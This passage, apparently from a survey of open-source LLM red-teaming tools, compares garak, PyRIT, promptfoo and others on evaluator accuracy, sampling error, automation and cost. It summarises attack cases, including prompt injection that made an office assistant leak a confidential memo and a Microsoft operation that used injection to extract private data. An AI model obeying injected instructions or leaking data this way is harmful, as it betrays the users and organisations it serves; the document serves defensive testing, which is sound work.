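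Some of the other margins look like unit errors. For PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, the printed margin is 0.1% on Command R and 22.7% on Llama 3. The researchers labelled only 45 of these conversations, so if the margin is the share that the evaluator got wrong, one mistake would make it 2.2%. The 0.1% may be a proportion of 0.1 (10%) with a percent sign added by accident. The margins for garak's gradient-based attacks, from 0.05% to 0.2%, look wrong for the same reason. These entries aren't reliable evidence that the evaluator is almost perfect.

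#### What has changed since

The study covers the tools as of about September 2024. PyRIT produced no report then, so the researchers had to illustrate its results with console screenshots. PyRIT has since gained its scanner, and *AuditKIT* (2026), a comparison of evaluation software, lists version 1.1.0 as current on 6 October 2026. Garak had reached version 0.13.2 by the time Erez and colleagues tested its evaluators. Developers have also replaced the four target models, so the 2024 rates show how much tools can differ but are too old to guide the choice of a tool or model today.

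### Newer tests of the tools

A more recent comparison, Orq's undated *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks*, tested the company's own tool, Evaluatorq, against promptfoo and DeepTeam. Each tool wrote attacks in the same five categories and sent them to three models. Orq tested each model on its own, as an agent with minimal instructions, and as an agent with strict ones.

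Orq then rescored all 5,624 attacks with a panel of three judge models that decided by majority vote. The tools' built-in judges had reported between 0.86 and 2.47 times as many successes as the panel. DeepTeam ranked first according to its own judge and last according to the panel, although the attacks and replies were the same.

| Tool | ASR on the agent with minimal instructions | ASR on the agent with strict instructions |
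|---|---|---|
| Evaluatorq | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| promptfoo | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepTeam | 22.0% | 4.6% |

These figures come from the panel, and they favour the company that published them. Orq states that there was no clear overall winner and lists several problems with its own test. A content filter blocked many of DeepTeam's attacks before they reached the target, which partly explains DeepTeam's low rates. Orq also gives no human labels for checking the panel, and the three judges' unanimous agreement on 83.1% of cases does not show that their verdicts were correct.

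The finding about built-in judges is more convincing than the ranking, because it counts against every tool in the test, including Orq's. It also fits the results for garak. Orq concludes that a tool's rate is meaningful only when compared with earlier rates from the same tool.

The target matters just as much when reading a score. One of promptfoo's multi-turn attacks succeeded in 80% of attempts on the agent with minimal instructions, the highest rate in the study, but in 5% on the agent with strict instructions. Orq estimated that the type of target explained 39% of the variation in results and the choice of tool 17%. The target's share would probably have been smaller if Orq had tested three well-defended agents instead of including a deliberately weak one.

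Brokman and colleagues called for a shared benchmark on which developers could test the scanners. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, built one from ten open-source agent applications, including a shop, a trading agent and a banking assistant. It has 46 scenarios, each with a fixed goal for the attacker and limits on what the attacker may do. A separate program checks the application's records to see whether the attack succeeded, so the tool's own verdict doesn't affect the result.

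GreyZone includes adapters for promptfoo, PyRIT, DeepTeam and Dreadnode, which should allow a much fairer comparison than the earlier ones. So far, Zhou and colleagues have reported only two case studies, both with promptfoo. In one, ten messages failed to make a coding agent reveal a secret key. In the other, an office assistant published details from a confidential memo about a merger. They point out that a failed attack in GreyZone shows only that the tool didn't break the application under those conditions, not that the application is secure.

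### Sampling error

Even a perfect evaluator leaves some uncertainty, because a different sample of prompts could have given a different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For an observed rate p on n prompts, one standard method, the Wilson interval, is

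(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

In the study by Brokman and colleagues, PyRIT's multi-turn attacks had an ASR of 45% on GPT-4o. That rate comes from only 20 prompts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%. Garak's ASR of 55% comes from 802 jailbreak prompts, so its interval is narrower, from about 52% to 58%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many prompts.

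The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but variations on one idea are not. By the earlier formula for grouped data, if garak's 802 prompts came in families of 20 with a similarity ρ of 0.5, they would give about as much information as 76 independent prompts, and the interval would widen to between about 44% and 66%. These values are only illustrative, because the study doesn't report how similar the results were within families. A tester who has the full results can avoid guessing ρ by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, recalculating the ASR each time and taking the range of the middle 95% of the results. The 20 multi-turn prompts may also be related, which would make their interval even wider.

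Small differences between models are often within sampling error. On Giskard's 90 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3's rate was 2.2 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives an interval of about −6 to +11 points for that difference, so the test can't show which model was safer.

A team that sends the same prompts twice can learn more by comparing the results for each prompt than by comparing the totals. Suppose again that the bank's agent fails on 14 of 500 prompts in March and 6 of the same 500 in April. If eight prompts stopped causing failures and no new ones started, chance alone would produce a change that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If 12 stopped and 4 others started, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless the report also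 gives the results for each prompt.

A confidence interval covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for the evaluator's mistakes, and it applies only to prompts like those in the test. Garak's narrow interval of 52% to 58% doesn't conflict with PyRIT's score of 9%, because the two tools drew their prompts from different collections.

### Repeated tries

The number of tries can change an ASR more than the choice of attack does. A prompt with a 2% chance of success per try has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, by the formula given earlier for multi-turn attacks. For the same model, one tool might report 2% because it counts every try separately, while another might report 18% because it counts a prompt as successful if any of the ten tries worked.

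The average success rate for a single try isn't enough to calculate the success rate over several tries. Two models could each have an average single-try rate of 2% over 100 requests. If every request to the first model has a 2% chance of succeeding, about 18 of the 100 will succeed at least once in ten tries. If two requests to the second model always succeed and the other 98 never do, only those two will succeed in ten tries.

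Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison that gave one method far more attempts than the other. An earlier paper had reported a success rate of 89% for its own method against Llama 2 and 31% for GCG, the gradient attack. The new method collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to be a success. GCG got only one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

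They then repeated the original requests without a jailbreak. A small version of Llama 2 gave a harmful answer to 83% of 160 requests at least once in 50 tries. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model reached 88%, although a different judge scored it. A tool that counts the best of many tries should therefore also report the plain request's success rate over the same number of tries. The 83% depended on an unusually high temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The bank's customers can't change that setting, so repetition would probably work less well on the bank's agent.

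Scores for multi-turn attacks can also depend on how many messages the scenario allows. In GreyZone, the limit was five, and the office assistant disclosed the memo only after the fifth message. With a limit of four, the report would have recorded that the assistant resisted the attack.

Single-message and multi-turn tests can also rank models differently. In 2024 tests with PyRIT, Mistral Small had the highest success rate for single-message jailbreaks and GPT-4o had the highest for multi-turn attacks, though the multi-turn result came from only 20 prompts. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the network equipment company Cisco, found a similar difference in rankings among closed models from leading developers. A single ASR that combines both kinds of test depends on the proportion of each.

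### What a report contains

Most reports break the overall result down by type of attack. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes garak's report as a single web page with a score for each category of probes. The page doesn't show individual failures. To check whether a reported attack success was real, a reader has to open a separate file where garak saves the model's replies, one record per line.

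Other tools put more of the evidence in one place. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, users of Dreadnode's software can move from a project summary down to the individual prompts behind it. The software also automatically sorts findings by severity. In a test of Meta's Llama Scout model, the most severe finding scored 1.0 and the software rated it "Critical".

Severity ratings help a team decide what to read first, but a general scale can't account for a particular business. A tool might rate a short piece of malicious code as critical and a recommendation to buy a fund as minor. For a bank, the recommendation could be the more serious failure, since customers may act on it and anyone who wants malicious code can get it elsewhere. Team members who know the application should therefore review the ratings.

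#### Labels from risk lists

Many reports also attach labels from public lists of risks. One is the Top 10 for LLM applications from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. Its 2025 edition includes prompt injection (LLM01), disclosure of sensitive information (LLM02) and excessive agency (LLM06, an agent doing more than it should). Another is MITRE ATLAS, the American nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

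The labels give security teams a shared vocabulary and help them sort results from several tools. But a label records only what kind of attack the tool tried, so a clean result doesn't show that the risk is under control. DeepTeam's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* explains that the tool automatically matches each category on these lists to its own attacks. If the bank's agent passes every test labelled LLM01, that result covers only the prompt injections that DeepTeam's developers chose for that category.

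Some labels can be applied to a tool before anyone has run it. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) presents a package from the software company Databricks that contains 14 testing tools. The paper matches the package's capabilities to entries in MITRE ATLAS and calls the coverage comprehensive. Its table shows, for example, that the package can test for leaked data, but not how many tests there are, how good they are or whether they suit a particular application.

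Orq's comparison shows how a category's label can suggest a risk that the test didn't measure. One of its five categories was excessive agency (LLM06), but the agents it tested had no working tools, so an attack could succeed only by making the agent write something that looked like a tool call. The results can't show whether a real agent would delete an account or send an email without permission. CSET makes the more general point that each tool has a threat model built into its design and can mislead a team whose needs don't match that model.

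The number of tests behind a label matters too. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the highest true rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If no attack succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 78% for 2 attacks, 22% for 12 and 1% for 300. A report can therefore show no successful attacks across all ten OWASP categories while providing very little evidence about any of them. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) measured defences against the OWASP list with only 17 fixed prompts, fewer than two per category on average. It then repeated the test with paraphrased prompts to see whether the results depended on the exact wording. The bank could do the same with a small set of its own paraphrased prompts before it relies on a category result that shows no successful attacks.

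### Which comparisons hold

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The rates must estimate the same quantity, so a rate from one try can't be compared with a rate from the best of 392 tries. Each rate must also be a valid measurement, which requires suitable prompts and an accurate evaluator. In practice, the safest comparison uses the same tool, version, settings and evaluator for both runs.

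| Comparison | What it can show | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent before and after a change, with saved prompts | Whether the change helped against those prompts | Developers may have fixed only those prompts |
| Two models with the same tool and settings | Which model better withstands those attacks | The evaluator or attacker model may treat one of them differently |
| Two tools on one target, each with its own evaluator | Very little, although each may find real failures | Attacks, evaluators and ways of counting all differ |
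| Two tools on one target, rescored by one evaluator | Whose attacks worked better on that target | One tool may have had more tries, or lost attacks to a filter |

Comparing two models' scores is difficult because an evaluator can be equally accurate on both and still favour one. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time and the evaluator judges about 80% of the replies from each correctly. Its errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, so it reports an ASR of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. They recommend that testers publish the evaluator's error rates separately for each target.

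An attacker model can introduce a similar bias. In Orq's test, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks for all three tools. The attacks succeeded 8% to 14% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, a closely related model, and 15% to 39% of the time against the models from Google and Mistral. Orq warns against concluding that GPT-5 Mini is safer. The two OpenAI models probably had similar safety training, which may have kept the attacker from writing prompts that would have worked. Repeating the run with an attacker model from another developer would show whether the gap remains.

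"Same settings" includes anything that can change the replies or the count:

- the exact release of the target model, its system prompt, temperature, filters and tools
- the saved prompts, or the attacker model and its instructions
- the number of tries and the maximum number of turns
- the evaluator's model, rubric and cut-off
- whether the tool counts tries or requests, and what it does with errors and blocked messages

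Tools don't always keep all of this together. *AuditKIT* found that PyRIT 1.1.0 has no single identifier for the complete setup of a run. The bank would have to save the configuration with the results, along with the tool's version, since an update may change the attacks or the evaluator. It should also record the date of the run, because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name.

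## What automation and open code add to manual testing

Anyone can attack a chatbot without a tool by typing prompts into it. Advocates of public frameworks say that the frameworks make testing broader, faster and more repeatable than manual testing, let outsiders inspect and extend the code, avoid dependence on any one model vendor, and make it easier for security staff to get started. The most detailed measurements are of speed and success rates.

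### People and scripts on the same challenges

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of attacks on Crucible, a free website where people try to make language models reveal secrets or break other rules. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, from February 2024 to March 2025. Participants could type into a chat window or send messages from a program, and Crucible supplied sample code for the second method. All seven authors work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells red-teaming software.

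Crucible's logs did not record who had used a script, so the researchers inferred it. They used simple rules for the clear cases, counting a session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, for example, and one with 10 or fewer as manual. A classifier and two language models helped them sort the rest by the timing and content of the messages. The researchers acknowledge that this method probably mislabelled some manual sessions as automated.

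They then calculated how often a person who tried a challenge eventually solved it.

| How the person worked on the challenge | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automated and manual sessions | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual sessions only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |

Together, the two groups that used automation solved 69.5% of their challenges, 22 percentage points more than the manual group. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it doesn't seem to be due to differences in challenge difficulty. If the manual group had faced the same mix of challenges as the other two, its success rate would have been about 48%, almost unchanged.

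However, the two groups differed greatly in effort, with published averages of 472.5 attempts with automation and 8.0 without. Mulla and colleagues describe these as averages per session, but 868 automated sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the study's total. The averages fit that total if each covers all of one person's attempts at one challenge. Many manual users therefore sent a few messages and left, while anyone who wrote a script could program and had probably decided to persist. The study can't separate the effect of automation from these differences between users.

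*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, also warns against using the average participant in an open contest to represent human attackers, because beginners and people who resubmit the same attack can make up most of the entries. Counting attempts until the first success favours humans instead, because it penalises a program for making many attempts even though each one uses few resources. A fairer experiment would randomly assign equally skilled testers to work with or without a tool for the same number of hours.

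Manual successes were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. (The paper gives the ratio as 5.2, but these medians imply 7.7.) Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write scripts for puzzles they can solve in two minutes, so the easiest successes are almost all manual. Timing also began with the first message, so it excludes any earlier time spent on a script. The times for individual challenges are even less reliable. The text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes for a challenge that nobody solved by hand, according to the paper's table.

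#### Where people did better

Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits systematic searches, while people sometimes do better at creative tasks. In one of their examples, a script extracted a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, using a variation with a misspelled word. In another, a person obtained a secret with a twelfth message that presented the request as a guessing game.

The results for individual challenges only weakly support this division. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. People did better on the other five, but their lead on one of these, whatistheflag3, was only one percentage point. The table shows the remaining four beside similar challenges on which automation led.

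| Task | People led (manual / automated) | Automation led (manual / automated) |
|---|---|---|
| Extract knowledge the model protects | extractor: 33% / 27% | extractor2: 21% / 50% |
| Get hidden data out of a database | librarian: 41% / 25% | popcorn: 0% / 50% |
| Obtain a long secret despite a limit on reply length | squeeze2: 57% / 50%; squeeze3: 9% / 0% | squeeze1: 75% / 88% |

In every row, automation did better on a similar task. The automated rates also come from very few people, from 2 on squeeze3 to about 22 on popcorn. The data therefore don't show that people reliably do better on any particular kind of task.

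The study also provides little evidence about particular frameworks, because it doesn't report which tools the automated users ran. Many of the targets were models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5. Most challenges hid a secret, as in the Gandalf game, and a leaked secret is easier to score than investment advice.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tests a system that runs known attacks and proposes new ones. The system succeeded 75% of the time with only human-devised attacks, 78% with only its own, and 82% with both (86% in the paper's text). A program carried out all the attacks, so the result concerns the value of human ideas in a tool's library, not the value of a human tester.

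### What Microsoft automated and what it left to people

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that the growing number of products and risks made fully manual testing impractical, so the team developed PyRIT. They say it let them try more kinds of attack and find serious weaknesses faster. It also lets them repeat an attack to estimate how often it works, since a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The team is judging its own tool, however, and the paper includes no measured comparison with manual testing.

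When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the red team spent six weeks preparing hundreds of prompts and testing candidate models. Microsoft used PyRIT to produce variations of the prompts, send them in bulk and score the replies, but people still had to decide what to test.

Some attacks depended on knowledge of the whole application. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less widely used language to discover an application's internal functions. It then used prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. People wrote all of these prompts by hand. In another operation, the team found that an outdated video component let a specially made file reach internal systems. A scanner that only sends prompts to a model would probably have missed this flaw. Derczynski and colleagues also say that garak doesn't cover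 problems in the wider system, such as faulty access controls.

People also had to judge some of the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found judge models adequate for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team used experts in those fields. They also tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or considering self-harm, and developed guidelines for those tests with psychologists and doctors. For the bank, a tool could send the agent thousands of questions about investments, while a person might notice that the agent's sympathy for a bereaved customer sounds like sales pressure.

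#### Human choices inside an automated run

Even when a model writes every attack, a person usually writes the model's instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied these instructions while keeping the attack method fixed. They adapted five real sets of instructions to three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail. These 45 versions produced 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models.

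Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. There were only five original sets of instructions, so other differences between them could explain part of that gap. The researchers got better evidence by varying the level of detail directly. On one model, GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a specific dangerous act. A low success rate may therefore be due to the instructions as much as the target.

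### Why some red teamers did not rely on tools

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. They counted 15 of them as red teamers, of whom 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. Their complaints included inaccurate results, low performance and a poor fit with their needs. One said that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking.

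The study doesn't name the tools, so these complaints may not apply to garak or PyRIT. The sample is also too small to show how common the complaints are elsewhere. Some interviewees found narrower uses for automation. One had too few convincing examples of misinformation for a test and used ChatGPT to rewrite each example in several ways. The rest of the team then adopted the method.

Other obstacles were organisational. Red teaming often began after the product was finished, when a serious finding could delay its release. One interviewee's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. A tool can produce more findings, but managers still have to act on them. Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools might help red teamers present their findings in terms their organisations accept.

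Automation could also spare people from reading disturbing material. Interviewees described the strain of labelling violent or pornographic output, usually with no formal psychological support. But one pointed out that people first have to label such material to train the tools that would replace them.

### Repeatable tests

A tester who finds a failure by hand can save the prompt, and a tool can then replay it after every change to the application. Microsoft repeatedly tested and retrained Phi-3, and reported that harmful output fell in every category tested. Because the team wrote the prompts to provoke harm, the measured rates of harmful output overstate how often ordinary users would encounter it, but they can still help compare versions.

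Repeating a test gradually makes it less informative, because developers learn to pass the saved prompts. Derczynski and colleagues reject using garak as a benchmark because each user can configure it differently and a failure in one setting may be harmless in another.

### Inspecting and extending the code

The best evidence for the value of open code is that outsiders have found faults in it. Brokman and colleagues traced wrong verdicts to particular rules in the tools, and Erez and colleagues replaced garak's evaluators one at a time. A customer of a closed product might see only its verdicts. But publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will check or repair it. Erez and colleagues still found serious evaluator errors in a version of garak released well after Brokman and colleagues' study. Open code also doesn't show what happens inside a hosted service it depends on, such as the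 one that writes attacks for promptfoo.

Open code also lets people reuse each other's work. Researchers often publish attack code that needs substantial changes before it will run elsewhere, and garak's shared probes save other users from making those changes themselves. One tool can also build on another, as Microsoft's RAMPART does with PyRIT.

The 0DIN scanner is a larger example. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, built it on garak and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* lists a graphical interface, scheduled scans, comparisons between models and more detailed reports among the additions.

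The announcement also mentions 179 "community probes" in 35 families, which come from garak's own library, according to 0DIN's documentation for the scanner. 0DIN added six probes from its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for new attacks, so about 97% of the 185 probes come from garak. 0DIN scores the six new ones with its own open-source library and keeps further probes for paying customers.

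Reusing garak's probes let 0DIN concentrate on the interface and new attacks. It also means a bank that runs both garak and the 0DIN scanner will mostly repeat the same attacks. If the scanner keeps garak's detectors for the inherited probes, it will also repeat those detectors' mistakes.

### Model vendors and the entry barrier

Public tools let a customer test models from competing vendors with the same attacks. Garak has connectors for OpenAI, Cohere, Nvidia and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, among others, and can reach most other services through a general web connector. Brokman and colleagues showed that this works by running four tools on models from four companies.

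This independence is limited because the companies that own garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and promptfoo all develop models too. The licences offer some protection by letting others change the code or continue a project without its owner, but a team may still depend on one vendor for its attacker or judge model.

There is less evidence that these frameworks lower the entry barrier. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak partly for security teams with no experience of building AI systems. They write that skilled people were scarce and that practitioners learned mainly from one another on Twitter and Discord. With garak, a team can run a ready-made probe instead of reproducing an attack from a research paper. However, their paper doesn't test whether security staff can use garak well, and the tool's probes were only in English in 2024.

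Only about 5% of the cases on Crucible involved automation, even though the site supplied sample code. Writing a script may still have been too difficult for many users, but others may have found it quicker to type. Sinha and colleagues criticize the tools themselves, describing many as research code that nobody regularly maintains.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers can download the same tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT can jailbreak a target automatically using an uncensored model. If automation raises success rates, as the Crucible results suggest, it could raise them for attackers too.

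Sinha and colleagues argue, by analogy with conventional security, that open tools help defenders more than attackers. They accept that criminals misuse tools such as Metasploit and Kali Linux, a collection of security programs. But these tools also let defenders find weaknesses quickly and repeatably, and fix them before release. Derczynski and colleagues similarly expect that releasing garak may help malicious users at first, but that reporting the weaknesses it finds will lead to better defences.

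This argument depends on whether defenders can fix what they find. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many known weaknesses in AI systems have no fix. For example, researchers have worked for over a decade on altered images that fool image classifiers, with little progress. If the bank can't repair its model, finding the weakness first is less useful. The bank can still limit the damage by removing one of the agent's tools, adding a check before payments or delaying the release.

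How much public tools help attackers also depends on what attackers could do without them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, most models take little effort to jailbreak, and handwritten jailbreaks already circulate widely on internet forums. An attacker may need only one of these. Defenders benefit more from sending attacks in bulk because they have to check many possible attacks. Large automated attacks are also easier to notice, and Mulla and colleagues recommend limiting request rates and watching for requests sent at the regular intervals typical of scripts. Defenders can lift the rate limits on their own test copy of a system, but attackers have to work within them.

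This evidence doesn't establish whether attackers or defenders gain more from tools for language models. Sinha and colleagues support their claim with experience from conventional software. The Phi-3 tests show a benefit to one defender, and the Crucible results suggest that attackers may benefit, but neither study measures the benefits to both sides.

Developers can also publish a tool without publishing every attack. Feffer and colleagues withheld their raw attacks but offered them on request to researchers and the safety teams of affected developers. Mozilla adds probes to the free scanner after the weaknesses they test for have gone through its disclosure process, which gives model developers some time to respond before everyone can run the attack.

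## What a test run costs

Garak, PyRIT and promptfoo are free to download, but a hosted model's provider charges for every message, and a tool can easily send thousands of attacks. The attacker model and judge model add further charges. A team's total cost therefore depends mostly on how many calls a run makes, how much text each call contains and how long people spend reading the results.

### The cost formula

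The number of calls to the target is a product:

target calls = prompts × variants × repeats × turns.

Variants are the versions of each prompt that the transforms produce, including the original. Repeats are the number of times the tool sends each version. A single-message attack has one turn, so sending 100 prompts from the bank in four versions, five times each, takes 2,000 calls. Doubling any one of these numbers doubles the total, and testing three models instead of one triples it.

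Providers set one price for input tokens and another, usually higher, for output tokens. The cost of all the model calls is

C = Σᵣ nᵣ · (iᵣpᵣ + oᵣqᵣ),

where r stands for each role in turn (target, attacker and judge). For each role, n is the number of calls, i and o are the average input and output tokens per call, and p and q are the prices per input and output token. If the team runs a model on its own or rented hardware, the cost of that hardware replaces the model's term in the sum. Staff time comes on top.

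Testers can easily overlook repeats because the tool sets a default. Garak sends each prompt five times unless the tester changes the setting, because a model's replies vary and a single try reveals little, according to its *FAQ*. Many of its probes are also set to use up to 256 prompts each, and a default run can exceed 80,000 requests. Promptfoo also defaults to five, but its *Red team Configuration* defines this as five different tests for each plugin, which the tool then passes to three default strategies.

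### A scan of single messages

Erez and colleagues, who replaced garak's evaluators, also published what their scans cost. They counted at most 1,800 prompts per scan, each sent once, and limited every reply to 512 tokens. The target's replies cost $14.86, although the caption of their cost graph gives $14.38. Having Grok-4.1 judge every reply added $5.25, for a total of about $20.

That is about 0.8 cents for each reply and 0.3 cents for each judgment. The true figures may be lower, because Erez and colleagues report roughly 23,000 replies from nine scans, or about 2,550 per scan. They also calculated all costs from Azure's prices for Grok-4.1, so the $14.86 may differ from what the actual targets cost. At 0.6 to 0.8 cents per reply, garak's default run of 80,000 requests would cost roughly $470 to $660 before any judging. The $20 scan cost less partly because it was much smaller.

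The judge cost less than the target because it returned only one token per reply, and almost all of its cost came from input. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) shows the same pattern at September 2026 prices. Three Qwen models returned 211,386 judgments for about $288, and 96% of that paid for input. Each judgment used about 7,550 input tokens on average and cost 0.14 cents.

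#### Paying for a judge only where it helps

Erez and colleagues also calculated the cost of replacing garak's evaluators with the judge model one at a time, starting where it improved accuracy most. The first few replacements raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of the scan. The next group raised accuracy to 88.6% and brought the added cost to $1.66. Replacing the rest brought the added cost to $5.25 but raised accuracy only to 89.3%, slightly below its peak of 89.9% after 17 replacements.

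Much of the waste comes from one category, Latent Injection, which hides instructions in long passages of text. It used 47.4% of the judge's input tokens, or roughly $2.50. In that category, the judge matched the verifier on 91.3% of replies, while garak's own evaluator matched it on 89.3% at no extra cost.

The $0.15 doesn't include the cost of finding out which evaluators to replace. Erez and colleagues first had to run the judge on every category and the verifier on 22 of them. A team with the same version of garak could reuse their ranking. A team that tests a different kind of target, or uses a different judge, would have to check the ranking on its own target's replies.

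### Ten-turn conversations

Suppose the bank wants to compare three models as the basis for its agent. It writes 100 objectives, with five attempts at each and ten turns per attempt. That makes 100 × 5 × 10 × 3 = 15,000 calls to the targets. An attacker model writes each message and a judge model scores each reply, so the run makes 45,000 calls in total.

The text grows faster than the number of turns. Most models keep no memory between calls, so the tool or the application resends the whole conversation each time. If each turn adds t tokens, T turns send

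t · (1 + 2 + … + T) = t · T(T + 1)/2

input tokens. With 300 tokens per turn, the first call sends 300 tokens and the tenth sends 3,000. The ten calls together send 16,500, not the 3,000 that a quick estimate would give. Twenty turns would send 63,000, nearly four times as many as ten.

The table shows the cost of this run, assuming 200 tokens per reply, 100 per attack message and 50 per verdict. It also assumes that the attacker and judge process as many input tokens as the target. The Qwen price is Amazon's as of September 2026. The other prices come from *T-MAP* (March 2026), a paper on a program that searches for attacks on agents.

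| Role | Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First target | Qwen3-235B | $0.22 / $0.88 | 8.25 million | 1 million | $2.70 |
| Second target | GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | 8.25 million | 1 million | $4.06 |
| Third target | Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 / $25.00 | 8.25 million | 1 million | $66.25 |
| Attacker | DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.28 / $0.42 | 24.75 million | 1.5 million | $7.56 |
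| Judge | Qwen3-235B | $0.22 / $0.88 | 24.75 million | 0.75 million | $6.11 |
| Total | | | 74.25 million | 5.25 million | about $87 |

The budget would have come to about $40 if it had not included the cost of re-sending the conversation history. The most expensive target accounts for three quarters of the total, so the choice of target affects the cost of this run more than the choice of attacker or judge.

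Agents cost more than this to test because each call also includes the system prompt and a description of every tool. If these take up 2,000 tokens, ten calls add 20,000 input tokens, more than the conversation itself. The agent may also call its model several times to answer one message, for example when it looks up a customer, opens a letter and then writes a reply. In *T-MAP*, most tests of agents with a single set of tools cost under $5, but the test of an agent that works with files cost $13.67 because its tool descriptions and records of past actions were longer.

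Price per token can also be a poor guide to the cost of a test. *T-MAP* repeated a test on several target models, and the cost ranged from $1.47 for GPT-OSS-120B to $20.51 for Opus 4.6. Opus cost about 14 times as much to test, although its price per token was more than 50 times as high. GPT-OSS-120B apparently used about four times as many tokens.

### When the attacker or the judge costs most

Judging can cost more than running the target. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent develops new attack strategies. Its two runs cost $115.85, and judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending because three judge models read every prompt and reply. If the three cost about the same, using only one would have cut the total by roughly 36% to 48%. In Erez and colleagues' test of garak, a vote among three judges was slightly less accurate than the best judge alone, so a team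 should check that extra judges improve the labels before paying for them.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, as the attacker to explore ways to inject instructions into agents. The attacker cost an estimated $115 and the targets about $20. The paper reports about $20 in direct spending because a Claude Code subscription covered the attacker. A team without a subscription, or with one that doesn't allow this use, would need to budget about $135.

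For both systems, most of the cost comes from discovering reusable attacks before routine testing begins. Testing another model with AutoRISE's finished attacks costs $1 to $3. With the discovery cost spread over 20 models, the total would be about $7 to $9 per model, provided that the attacks still work when the twentieth is tested.

### Running the models on local hardware

A team that runs its own models pays for hardware by the hour, whether or not the models are busy. *AgenticRed* (2026) reports a five-day run with an attacker model, a target and a judge, each on its own graphics processor (GPU). Renting the GPUs for the 360 GPU-hours would have cost an estimated $500 to $1,000, compared with about $10 for calls to a hosted model. The researchers consider the rental estimate an upper bound because other people were using the same GPUs.

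Their estimate implies that renting a GPU costs about $1.40 to $2.80 per hour. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, measured 600 to 1,035 tokens per second on busy servers and used 800 per GPU-second for its cost comparisons. At that speed, a rented GPU would produce a million tokens for about $0.50 to $1.00. This figure is rough because the two papers used different hardware and models, but it is close to the $0.60 to $1.20 that Amazon charged for a million output tokens from the three Qwen models. If the GPU is busy only a tenth of the time, each token costs ten times as much. Local hardware therefore saves money mainly for teams that keep it busy or already own it.

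Training an attacker model takes much more computing than running one. *AutoPI* reproduced one stage of training for the CtH system, which took 28,800 calls to the target and 13 hours on two GPUs. CtH's full training had three such stages, which *AutoPI* estimates would have taken about 78 GPU-hours with local targets. The same researchers built the attack library from *Agent Against Agent* with 633 calls in about an hour.

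### How long a run takes

Run times range from seconds to weeks. garak's *reading the results* shows a very small scan that finished in 11.90 seconds. By default, garak sends requests one after another, which its guide to faster runs warns often takes days and sometimes weeks. The guide recommends sending 32 prompts at a time to a hosted model.

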